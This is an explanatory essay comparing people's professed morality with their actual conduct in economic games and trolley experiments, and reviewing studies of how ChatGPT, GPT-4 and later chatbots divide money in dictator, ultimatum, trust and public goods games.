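# Whether language models mirror the morality people profess or the way people act

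## What would it mean for a model to mirror people's words or their deeds?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn to generate text mostly from things people have written. People now bring moral questions to these chatbots, and some social scientists use the models in place of human participants in experiments. People often profess a stricter or kinder morality than they practise, and both uses depend on which of the two the models have picked up. Human writing contains both, the first in moral advice and public declarations, and the second in memoirs, court reports and complaints about what somebody did.

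*Professed morality* is what people say is right, or say they would do, when nothing depends on the answer. *Conduct* is what people do when the choice has real consequences for themselves or others. The two can differ in the *dictator game*, a simple economics experiment in which one player divides a sum, say $100, with another, who must accept the division. A researcher can get four different human answers from it.

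In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide $100 with another. An equal split is the natural reference point when people are asked which division is fair. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats it as the game's social norm, a rule that dictators find psychologically uncomfortable to break. When people say what they would give if they had the $100, they make a *hypothetical choice*, which pays nothing and harms no one. If they are actually given the money to divide, their decision is an *incentivized choice*. Economists call the difference between hypothetical and incentivized choices in the same task *hypothetical bias*. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) compared the two in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, where 1,195 people decided online how to split £1 and were randomly assigned to real payment, a one-in-ten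 chance of payment, or no payment.

Even paid participants know that somebody is studying them. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts* suggests that a small gift in the laboratory may only be a way of taking part, since someone who gives nothing has come in, read the instructions, done nothing and left with the money. Outside the laboratory, anyone carrying cash could split it with a stranger at any moment. Winking and Mizer, in an abstract that Decision Science News reprints, argue that the game is truly anonymous only if participants don't know they are participating, so they moved it to a bus stop in Las Vegas. An accomplice who claimed to be late for a ride to the airport offered people waiting alone $20 in casino chips, a believable story because chips are worth little to somebody leaving town. The researchers then counted how many chips people gave to a second accomplice, who stood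 nearby on the phone.

In a hypothetical town, residents call $50 fair, say they would give $40, give $25 when the money is real, and give nothing at the bus stop. A model that answers $50 matches their idea of fairness but exceeds what they give by $25 when the money is real and by $50 at the bus stop. If the $25 is an average of half the residents giving $50 and half giving nothing, a model that always answers $25 matches the average but no individual resident. So a claim that a model is "more generous than people" is incomplete without the *human baseline*, the human data with which researchers compare the model's choices.

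### The games and the selfish player

Four other games add something to the dictator game, such as a threat or a chance to create wealth together. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, describe the standard rules of most of them and what a purely selfish player, who cares only about their own money, would choose. In the dictator game, a purely selfish player gives nothing, because a dictator who gives $30 of the $100 ends with $70, one who gives nothing ends with $100, and the other player can do nothing about it.

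The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. One player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, because $1 is more than nothing, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. A selfish proposer who fears that the responder will reject a low offer has a reason to offer more. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) uses the veto to test for strategic thinking, since a player trying to maximize their money should offer at least as much when the responder can reject the offer as when they can't.

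In the *trust game*, an investor sends money that the experimenter multiplies, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the investor has $100 and sends $50, the receiver gets $150. If the receiver then returns $75, the investor ends with $125 and the receiver with $75. A selfish receiver returns nothing, and a selfish investor who foresees that sends nothing, which leaves the pair with $100 in total instead of $200.

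The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots a version with four players. Each player decides how much of their own money to pay into a common pot, and each then receives half of the pot's total. If all four start with $20 and pay in everything, each gets $40. If one of them pays in nothing, the pot shrinks to $60 and everyone receives $30, which leaves the one who held back with $50. Every dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the payer, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four reason this way, each ends up with $20 instead of $40.

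Bartoš and Levely note that a public goods game with two players reduces to the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A selfish player defects because it pays more whatever the other does: 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects.

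Kindness is only one possible motive in most of these games. A player may make a large ultimatum offer out of caution, send money in the trust game as a bet on getting more back, or contribute to the pot to make the total grow. The dictator game removes those explanations because the total is fixed and nobody can retaliate. It is therefore the best of the five games for separating professed morality from conduct, but it is also the most artificial.

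### From text to assistant

A *base model* is a language model trained only to continue text. Its developers give it passages from the internet and other sources, have it estimate the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and the finished model assigns probabilities to possible continuations. An economics textbook, a children's story and an anonymous confession would each continue "I had $100 to share with a stranger, so I gave" differently. The model's probabilities reflect some blend of such texts, depending on the preceding words, rather than a rule someone wrote for dividing money.

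Developers turn this into an *aligned model* by training it further to be a helpful assistant. People write good answers for the model to imitate. Evaluators then rank several of the model's outputs, and the developers train it to produce more of what the evaluators ranked highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers may also add safety restrictions. This training need not involve money games, and Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned the two ChatGPT models they tested towards particular choices in such games.

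Ratings can still shift such choices indirectly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the idealised result of this kind of training as a formula:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before the ratings, r(x) is the score that represents the evaluators' approval, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of "keep it all" and a 50% chance of "split it equally", and the equal split scores two points higher. The probability of an equal split then rises to about 88% if β is 1, and to about 98% if β is 0.5. A moderate preference among evaluators can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Whether this effect or the original training text explains any generosity a model actually shows has to be tested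 by experiment.

### Four ways of asking

The form of the question matters as much for models as for people. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a situation in which someone witnesses a crime and the culprit turns out to be, for instance, their best friend, and varies only the last sentence. The model's answer to "Is it right to report it in that situation?" is a moral judgment. Its answer to "Do people report it in that situation?" is its *prediction of people*, and its answer to "Do you report it in that situation?" is its *own choice*. Psychologists make the same distinctions when studying humans, between injunctive norms (what others approve of), descriptive norms (what others do) and behavioural intentions.

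Researchers can also ask what a described person would do. Before the game began, Mei and colleagues gave the chatbot an occupation, such as mathematician or legislator, and a list of that occupation's usual tasks. Shapira and colleagues used characters such as a selfish player and a fairness-minded one. An answer in character depends on the description, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves without one. But even without an assigned occupation, the model had a particular role when it divided money with a stranger in the dictator game. Mei and colleagues kept OpenAI's suggested opening instruction, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant.

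Polachek and colleagues tried adding a sentence that told the model to imitate human behaviour while it made an offer, which falls somewhere between making its own choice and predicting a person's. Shapira and colleagues insist on separating playing a game from predicting how people play it, since a model that played like the selfish textbook player would be bad at predicting people who don't play that way. For each decision, they use the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "accept" and "reject", which captures uncertainty that a single written answer would hide. They then scale these probabilities to add up to one. If the model puts 0.6 on "accept" and 0.2 on "reject", with the rest on irrelevant words, the prediction is a 75% chance of acceptance.

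A model might therefore predict accurately how people act and still choose, for itself, what people only profess. Mei and colleagues could not pay the chatbots, so they asked how the chatbots would behave. In that respect, a model's own choice in a money game is always hypothetical, and its closest human counterpart is a person answering without pay. Comparing it with the choices of paid human players mixes the difference between model and human with the difference between unpaid and paid play.

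### Two meanings of "normative"

Papers in this field often call a model's behaviour "normative", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean *morally approved*, as in fair, cooperative or otherwise endorsed by other people. It can also mean *prescribed by game theory* as the rational choice. The usual prescription is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Shapira and colleagues use both senses. They say that evaluators reward cooperative and fair answers, and they measure how close a model's predictions are to Nash equilibrium.

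In some games, the morally approved choice is also the game-theoretic one. When two hunters can catch a stag only together, hunting it together is a Nash equilibrium and also what a decent partner would do. But in a dictator game where money is the only payoff, the morally approved choice is to give $50, while the game-theoretic choice is to give nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are to cooperate and to defect, respectively. Because the two can differ, "morally approved" and "game-theoretic" are safer labels than a single word for both.

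The prescription to keep everything rests on the assumption that only money counts. Game theorists work with preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, and the Internet Encyclopedia's article lists guilt among the things that can enter a payoff. A simple formula shows how much this changes. Let M be the sum, s the share given away, and k the strength of a person's discomfort at departing from an equal split:

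value to the dictator = (1 − s)·M − k·(½ − s)²

The first term is the money kept and the second is the discomfort. The best share to give is s = ½ − M/(2k), or zero where that is negative. With $100 to divide, someone with k = 200 gives a quarter, someone with k = 100 gives nothing, and someone with a very large k gives nearly half. All three are rational by game-theoretic standards, but only the one with k = 100 looks like the selfish player.

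### What each hypothesis predicts

The same formula helps separate the two hypotheses about models. When the money is imaginary, the first term drops out and only the discomfort remains, so anyone who cares about the rule at all answers "half". If models mirror words, their own choices in the dictator game should average close to an equal split. Their ultimatum game offers should be about the same, because half is fair whether or not the other player can reject it. If models mirror deeds, they should give about as much in the dictator game as people do when the money is real, and offer more in the ultimatum game because the other player can reject the offer.

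How much a model's answers vary is a separate test. People share a standard of fairness, so a model that repeats it should give nearly the same answer every time. Conduct depends on each person's k, so a model that mirrors conduct should reproduce the whole range of behavior, including keeping everything. The comparison needs care because many answers from one model are not the same kind of data as one answer each from many people.

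The share a person gives falls as M rises. A person with k = 200 gives 47.5% of $10, 25% of $100 and nothing at all of $200. Professed fairness doesn't change with the sum, since half is as fair for $10,000 as for $10. The falling share does assume that discomfort depends only on the share given; if discomfort also grew in proportion to the sum, the share would stay constant. Whether people attend more to their own gain as stakes rise is a key question in economics, according to Polachek and colleagues. They add that stakes also matter in the ultimatum game specifically because rejecting a stingy offer costs the responder more when the sum is large. For a language model, the stake is only a number in the prompt, so a falling share would mean that it had reproduced a human pattern without being tempted by the money.

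None of these measurements is enough on its own to show whether a model mirrors words or deeds. If a model always kept all the money, whether the stake was $100 or any other amount, its narrow spread and flat response to the stake would be what we expect of a model that mirrors words, but its mean would rule that out. It would match the deeds of the most selfish people but not the range of human conduct. It would most closely resemble the selfish player in economics textbooks, who also appears often in the text that models learn from.

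## How far do people's moral words and deeds diverge?

To judge whether a model resembles people's words or their deeds, we need to know how much the two differ. Psychologists measure this by having one group imagine a moral choice and another group face it. The difference is sometimes huge and sometimes small, and in at least one experiment the people who faced the choice behaved better than those who imagined it had predicted of themselves.

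### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 each. The researchers told them that another volunteer, whom they had just met, would receive a painful electric shock in each of 20 rounds. Participants could pay up to £1 per round to weaken the shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, the researchers multiplied the remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could leave with £200. Participants felt a mild sample shock beforehand, then watched the other person's hand on video during the rounds. The other volunteer was an accomplice and the researchers had filmed the shocks earlier, but participants believed the video was live.

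Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep, on average, £1.53 of the £20. The participants with real money kept an average of £12.52. All of those participants kept something, while only 7% of the readers said they would. Still, a selfish player would have kept all £20, and the participants gave up an average of £7.48 to spare a near-stranger pain, even though each of those pounds might have turned into ten.

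Part of this gap probably comes from the form of the question. The readers chose between spending the £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping the money, while the participants with real money made 20 separate decisions on a sliding scale. A reader who would have paid 40p a round had no obvious way to say so. The average and spread of the readers' answers almost exactly match what we would see if two people kept everything and 24 kept nothing.

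FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more increasingly lifelike imaginary versions. The first was a longer written description, and the second took participants through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, participants also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but still had to imagine the money and the pain. The amount kept rose at every step, and in the most lifelike version it was statistically indistinguishable from the amount people kept for real. The two groups had only 15 and 20 people, so a difference of a few pounds could easily have gone unnoticed. But people still kept more after the final step, which used the same 20 rounds and imaginary money, so neither the form of the question nor the absence of real money can explain the whole gap.

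FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who have little information about a situation fall back on the rule against harming others. If so, hypothetical bias arises partly because the scenarios lack detail. This matters for language models because researchers often give them only a short written scenario.

### When there is nothing to gain

Words and deeds can also differ when no money is at stake. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment at Ghent University modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which somebody can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The researchers put 192 students, one at a time, in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that a very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless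 the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the cages and said whether they would press the button.

Among the readers, 34% would have left the button alone, compared with 16% of the students who stood in front of the mice. Refusing to redirect the shock follows a rule against actively causing harm, which philosophers call a deontological choice. Pressing the button minimises total harm, which is the utilitarian choice. The students were therefore more utilitarian in their actions than in their hypothetical answers. Whether that made their actions better or worse depends on one's ethics, but they were at least not professing a kind morality while practising a selfish one.

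The deception is a weakness because the students were, on average, 55% certain that no shock would follow. Most of them still felt very uncomfortable, and the results were similar without the 12 who were completely certain. Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the experiment was not the first of its kind, citing their own earlier work.

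### Does a person's answer predict that person's choice?

People's answers can differ on average from their behaviour and still perfectly predict how people will compare with one another. If everyone kept exactly £11 more than they said they would, their answers would still rank them correctly by generosity. So the size of the gap and the predictive value of people's answers need separate tests.

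Bostyn and colleagues tested the second with ten hypothetical dilemmas, which the students answered before they dealt with the mice. The students rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice one victim to save several. Each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among those who only imagined the mice, and by 1.35 among those who saw them. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and they concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. However, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several reported less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

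Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and disagreed. With both groups combined, people's earlier answers did predict their choice, and how well they predicted it did not differ significantly between the groups. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) replied that they had based their conclusion on three findings, the first being the difference in the average choice. They had also written in their original article that the test with real mice had more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect that exists. The published numbers support Evans and Brandt. The group that faced real mice was more than twice as large, but so few of its members left the button alone that the two estimates are about equally uncertain, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error. Although the experiment is good evidence that real mice changed the average choice, it is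 poor evidence that people's answers don't predict what they will do.

Later experiments found a weak link between people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, published in 2025, Bostyn and a larger team replaced the mice with people and made the shocks genuine. Two of the researchers' accomplices would receive a painful shock unless the participant had a third accomplice shocked instead. Participants who wanted to intervene had to approach the third person, make eye contact and press a button on that person's shoulder, Bostyn writes in the essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The 794 participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Those answers "moderately predict" the real choices, according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in the essay.

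The participants then watched the shocks and faced the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Others gave reasons that fit neither the utilitarian nor the deontological view, for instance that the two people sitting together at least had each other. What people say only weakly predicts what they do, but according to Bostyn, even a person's first real choice in this experiment did not predict their second.

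*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) followed up with 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier, and had them decide which of several other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their own bonuses were not at risk. People who had always chosen the fewest deaths in the old questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the fewest lost bonuses. Pulling the lever when this saved nobody did not significantly predict similar choices later. Losing a dollar is a small harm and the old questions were about lives, so the experiment cannot measure hypothetical bias, but it suggests that what people say about such dilemmas contains some lasting information about how they act.

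### Forecasts of one's own behaviour

A forecast of one's own behavior resembles a hypothetical choice, but researchers can check it against what the person later does. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people think themselves kinder than others because they are wrong about themselves or because they are wrong about others. The results, which Dunning (2013) gives in *The paradox of knowing*, show that students were wrong mainly about themselves. Before a charity sale, 83% of students forecast that they would buy a daffodil, and on average the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one. Only 43% did. In a prisoner's dilemma, 84% said they would cooperate, and the students expected 64% of others to cooperate. The actual rate was 61%.

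Another experiment by the same pair involved dividing a hard task and an easier one between oneself and someone else. ScienceBlog (2001) reported that many students predicted they would take the hard task, especially if the other person was a 10-year-old girl. Most of those who actually had to decide took the easier task, and they did so just as often when that left the hard one to the girl.

People also underestimate how much the situation will affect them. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of someone who was either alone or in a group of three. People predicted that they themselves would help about 90% of the time in both cases, and that others would help 72% of the time when alone and 50% in the group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%. People overestimated how often others would help, but the 22-point drop they predicted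 for others was close to the actual drop of 27, while they predicted no drop for themselves.

So people can hold a fairly realistic view of others alongside a flattering view of themselves, and a model may learn both from their writing. But people can also misjudge others. FeldmanHall and colleagues also surveyed 88 people about their experiment with shocks, and 74% expected future participants to keep less money when the choice was real than when it was imaginary. Participants in the experiment had actually kept more when the choice was real.

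The error also varies between cultures. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies in which people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would donate to other children. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. A model trained mostly on English text might therefore learn from people whose words and deeds diverge more than most people's, although nobody has shown this.

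Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould found in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011) that people can also underestimate how morally they will act. Some participants took a maths test on which they could cheat, and others only forecast how much they would cheat on it. Those who took the test cheated less than the forecasters expected to. They also showed more physiological arousal, and the researchers concluded that the forecasters had failed to anticipate how strongly their emotions would restrain them.

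The contrast may arise because being honest on a test only requires not cheating, while buying a daffodil or paying to stop a shock takes effort or money. People may overestimate their readiness to do good and underestimate their reluctance to do wrong. The mouse experiment doesn't fit this neatly, since more people pressed the button when the choice was real than when it was imagined, but both options in that experiment caused harm.

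### From paid games to everyday life

A paid game measures conduct only under the conditions of an experiment. In a study titled *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several money games, observed them in social situations in the field, and asked about their past behaviour. People's choices in the games were poor predictors of both what they did in the field and what they reported having done before. Somebody who splits the money evenly in a dictator game may be no more likely than average to help a stranger.

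The level of generosity seen in laboratories may not hold outside them either. At Winking and Mizer's bus stop in Las Vegas, people gave the stranger none of their casino chips. But most situations in which people are generous differ greatly from this one, so it would be rash to conclude that generosity exists only in laboratories. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, warn against building sweeping theories on a single set-up, using the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which is known mainly for the finding that 65% of participants went up to the maximum shock of 450 volts.

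Paid games remain more informative about conduct than unpaid ones, because players who give money away end up with less of it. But a model that perfectly reproduced people's choices in a paid dictator game might still not have learned how they treat colleagues or neighbours, since people's behaviour in games is only weakly linked to their behaviour in the field.

### What a model would do in these tasks

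When a model is asked what it would choose, its answers should be close to the middle column of this table if it mirrors what people say, and close to the right-hand column if it mirrors what people do.

| Task | People's words | People's deeds |
|---|---|---|
| £20 against another person's pain (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | Keep £1.53 | Keep £12.52 |
| Redirecting a shock from five mice to one (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% redirect | 84% redirect |
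| Buying a daffodil for charity (Dunning) | 83% buy | 43% buy |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Dunning) | 84% cooperate | 61% cooperate |
| Helping with spilled jigsaw pieces, alone (Dunning) | About 90% help | 50% help |
| Helping with spilled jigsaw pieces, in a group (Dunning) | About 90% help | 23% help |

Some of these tasks would be much better than others at distinguishing a model that mirrors people's words from one that mirrors their deeds. Most people say they would redirect the shock and most do, and the same is true of cooperating, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would match both words and deeds. The daffodil task is more useful because most people say they would buy one, but most don't. The jigsaw task tests whether being in a group changes how often a model helps. A model that mirrored words would help as often in a group as alone, while one that mirrored deeds would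 help about half as often in a group.

In the £20 task, people who went through a lifelike but imaginary version kept about as much as people with real money, so a model that kept £12 after reading a long and vivid prompt could be mirroring either what people say or what they do. The short written scenario is the better test because people's words and deeds differ by £11 there.

A researcher also can't assume that a model's more virtuous answers reflect what people say rather than what they do. On the maths test, people forecast more cheating than actually occurred, so a model that mirrored their forecasts would admit to more cheating than one that mirrored their behaviour.

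## Were early chatbots more generous than people in money games?

In most of these games, the ChatGPT models of 2023 gave away more money than people did, although the money was imaginary and the margin was sometimes small. The main evidence comes from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). Several later comparisons reuse its games and human data. The study tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so its results are now historical.

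The human baseline is 88,595 people who played between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, an online platform for classroom economics experiments. They came from 59 countries, but most were high school or college students, and because they played for a class, some of their choices may have been hypothetical too. Mei and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the students and had each model play each role 30 times, starting a new conversation each time. In the dictator game, the prompt paired the model with another player and asked how it would like to divide $100, so the answers are the models' own choices rather than predictions of what people would do.

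### The results game by game

| Average choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: given away, out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Trust game: sent by the investor, out of $100 | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Trust game: returned by the receiver, out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Public goods game: paid in, out of $20 | $9.00 | $11.20 | $10.30 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in the first round | 45% | 77% | 92% |

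Some of these averages follow from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues list. In the trust game, for instance, every dollar sent is tripled, so a pair that starts with $100 ends with $100 plus twice the amount sent. Pairs of people ended with $187.36 on average, so human investors sent an average of about $44.

As dictator, GPT-4 split the money equally every time. GPT-3.5 most often gave $30, and its gifts ranged from $20 to $80. A substantial share of the students gave nothing, which neither model ever did.

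In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 again offered exactly $50 every time, as we would expect of a model that mirrors what people say. GPT-3.5 raised its average from $35 as dictator to $45 as proposer, and the students also offered more when the responder had a veto. So although GPT-3.5 gave more than people did, it raised its offers in response to the veto as they did, while GPT-4 did not.

GPT-4's answers favored fairness less when it was the responder. Asked for the lowest offer it would accept, it most often answered $1, with a second cluster of answers at $50. Fewer than a fifth of the students would have accepted $1. A selfish player would accept $1, so doing so is hard to call generous.

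The trust game had both the smallest difference between the models and people, in how much they invested, and one of the largest, in how much they repaid. GPT-4 invested only about $2 more than the average student. It usually sent $50 and never more, while many students sent the full $100. GPT-3.5 invested less than people, according to the payoffs Mei and colleagues report, although one of their captions says both models invested more. The paid web version of ChatGPT, which resembled GPT-4 in most other respects, sent only $20 on average. Both models were much more generous than people when repaying the investor. If the investor had sent $50, GPT-4 usually returned the $50 plus half of the $100 profit, and GPT-3.5 sometimes returned the entire $150.

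In the public goods game, GPT-4 contributed just over $1 more than people did, out of $20, and GPT-3.5 just over $2 more. The difference was far larger in the prisoner's dilemma. MobLab's version has players choose between a "push" card and a "pull" card, so a model couldn't pick the cooperative option by its name. GPT-4 chose the cooperative card in 92% of first rounds, compared with 45% for people. GPT-4's rate is closer to the 84% of Epley and Dunning's students who predicted they would cooperate than to the 61% who did. But those students played a different version of the game, and the difference between 45% and 61% shows how much the human rate can vary.

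When the other player defected in the first round, GPT-4 always defected in the second. In most conversations it then went back to cooperating, even though the other player had defected again.

### What goal would explain these choices?

Mei and colleagues also estimated what the models behaved as if they were trying to achieve. They assumed that a player maximizes a weighted average:

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

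A selfish player has b = 1, a player who cares only about the partner has b = 0, and one who cares equally about both has b = 0.5. For each value of b, the researchers calculated the best possible result against a randomly drawn student and measured how far the actual choices fell short of it. Across all games, the shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both models and at b = 0.6 for people.

Even the small difference between 0.5 and 0.6 can reverse a decision. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get $400 each and two defectors get $300 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets $700 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table shows what each choice is worth to a player with each weight.

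| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 400 | 400 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 350 | 420 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 350 | 280 |
| Defect against a defector | 300 | 300 |

Someone with b = 0.5 should cooperate whatever the other player does, and someone with b = 0.6 should always defect.

In the dictator game, however, the formula can't tell a fair player from a selfish one. The two payoffs always add up to $100, so with b = 0.5 their average is $50 however the dictator splits the money. A student who kept everything would fit the "equal weight" description as well as GPT-4 did. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this and also fit a second formula:

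(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

With b = 0.5, an equal split is now worth 50 and keeping everything is worth only 25. In the dictator game, the best-fitting weights on the player's own money are 0.66 for people, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4. These weights are better evidence than those from the first formula that the models put more weight on the other player's money.

In the ultimatum game, complete selfishness best fits the choices of both people and models. About 92% of the students would have accepted $50, so GPT-4's equal offers would have earned it $46 on average, compared with about $34 for human proposers. A selfish proposer who knew how these students respond would have made nearly the same offer, so GPT-4's equal split in this game is not evidence of altruism.

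The formula also doesn't explain GPT-4's investments. Every dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total, so a player who counts both payoffs equally should send all $100, but GPT-4 sent only $50. "Maximizing the average payoff" is therefore only a rough summary of how the models played across several games.

### Did the models just pick the middle?

A simpler explanation is that the models tended to choose the middle of whatever range they were given. The study included a bomb risk game, in which a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earns something for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. The choice affects no other player, so fairness has no role. Both models most often opened 50 boxes. GPT-4's most common choice was exactly half in this game, in the public goods game, and as dictator, proposer and investor.

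Opening 50 boxes also gives the highest expected winnings, so the models may have chosen it for that reason rather than because 50 is a round midpoint. And the words "fair" and "equally" stood out in GPT-4's answers in the dictator game. Picking the middle can't explain GPT-4's choices in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no middle option, or its usual decision to return $100 out of $150. But it could explain why GPT-4 invested and contributed slightly more than people did, because the human averages in both games were a little under half.

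An earlier study, *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), tested several older models with two prompts, because a model that merely repeated the largest or smallest number in its instructions could look self-interested.

### Observation and explanation

GPT-3.5 gave more in the dictator game when the prompt mentioned an onlooker or asked for reasons. Mei and colleagues created the onlooker by adding a sentence in which the game's host hands the model the $100, and the average gift rose from $35 to $42. When they instead asked the model to explain its choice, the average rose to $46 and an equal split became the most common answer. GPT-4 gave $50 in every case.

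With about 30 answers per version, the effect of the host is only just statistically significant, and the added sentence also changed where the money came from. Asking for an explanation had a clearer effect, but not in the ultimatum game, where GPT-3.5's average offer fell from $45 to $43, a difference that could easily be chance.

These results fit both hypotheses. People may act more generously when they know someone is watching, and a model could have learned that from descriptions of how they act. But a model asked for its reasons may also choose an equal split because that is the easiest division to justify. If so, the model would have moved towards what people profess.

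### Later chatbots in the same games

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), Xie, Liu and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the games with newer flagship models from five companies: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. They collected 50 answers per role from each model and compared them with those of the same MobLab players. Most of the models usually split the money equally, both as dictator and as proposer. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama, Claude and Mistral always cooperated, GPT-4o did so 94% of the time and Gemini 60%, compared with 45% for the human players.

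Gemini was the exception in other games too. In the public goods game, the best-fitting weight on its own payoff was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for people, which makes it more selfish than they were. Yet as proposer in the ultimatum game, it often offered the other player between $90 and $99. Xie and colleagues attribute these offers to particularly strong altruism, but Gemini may sometimes have reported the amount it meant to keep. In theory, a selfish proposer offers a few dollars and keeps the rest, so this mistake would produce the same numbers. It would also fit better with how Gemini played the public goods game. The published averages aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

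A different team found a more mixed picture in 2025. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 answers per role and again used the MobLab players as the baseline. These are the statistically significant differences from people:

| | Gave more than people | Gave less than people |
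|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen | None |
| Ultimatum game, as proposer | Qwen | None |
| Public goods game | DeepSeek | Qwen |

These models were thus most consistently generous in the dictator game, because people already offer a lot when the responder can reject the offer. The payoffs in the original study imply that the human offers that human responders accepted, which tended to be the higher ones, averaged about $51, so a model that offers $50 is no more generous. The same population gave away $26 as dictators, so a model that offers half in both games looks generous only in the dictator game.

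Qwen's results are also a reason not to treat generosity as a general trait, because it gave more than people in two games and less in a third. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o settled for $1 in all 100 conversations.

### Repaying trust

People treat a stranger they will meet once differently from a partner they will meet again. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, used the trust game to test whether chatbots do too. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the instructions into the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Both players started with 12 points, and the receiver could return any number of the points they then held. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

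In a single round, the models and the women sent similar amounts, around half of their points. The women returned 17% of what they held, Claude 23% and ChatGPT-4 32%. This difference could decide whether an investor gains or loses points. If an investor sends 8 points, the receiver has 36. The investor would get back about 6 at the women's average rate and more than 11 at ChatGPT-4's.

When the players knew they would play six rounds with the same partner, the women doubled the share they returned in the first round, to 34%. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17% to 21%. Bard and ChatGPT-4 also sent less than the women. The women's increase makes sense because a receiver who repays generously can expect more trust in the next round, but Ou and colleagues found no stable sign that the models took this into account. A model can therefore be more generous than people in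 a one-off encounter and less generous in a lasting relationship, because only the people adapt.

Unusually, each model played against itself, generating many games in one reply, so it produced both the amount entrusted and the amount repaid. This is more like writing a script for two players than deciding as one of them, and it makes the results harder to compare with those from MobLab.

### What "more altruistic than humans" meant

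In these papers, "more generous than people" described averages. Mei and colleagues say that where the chatbots differed from typical players, they tended towards the altruistic and cooperative end of the human range. GPT-4's equal split was within that range. The model gave more than the average student, but many students also gave half and some gave more.

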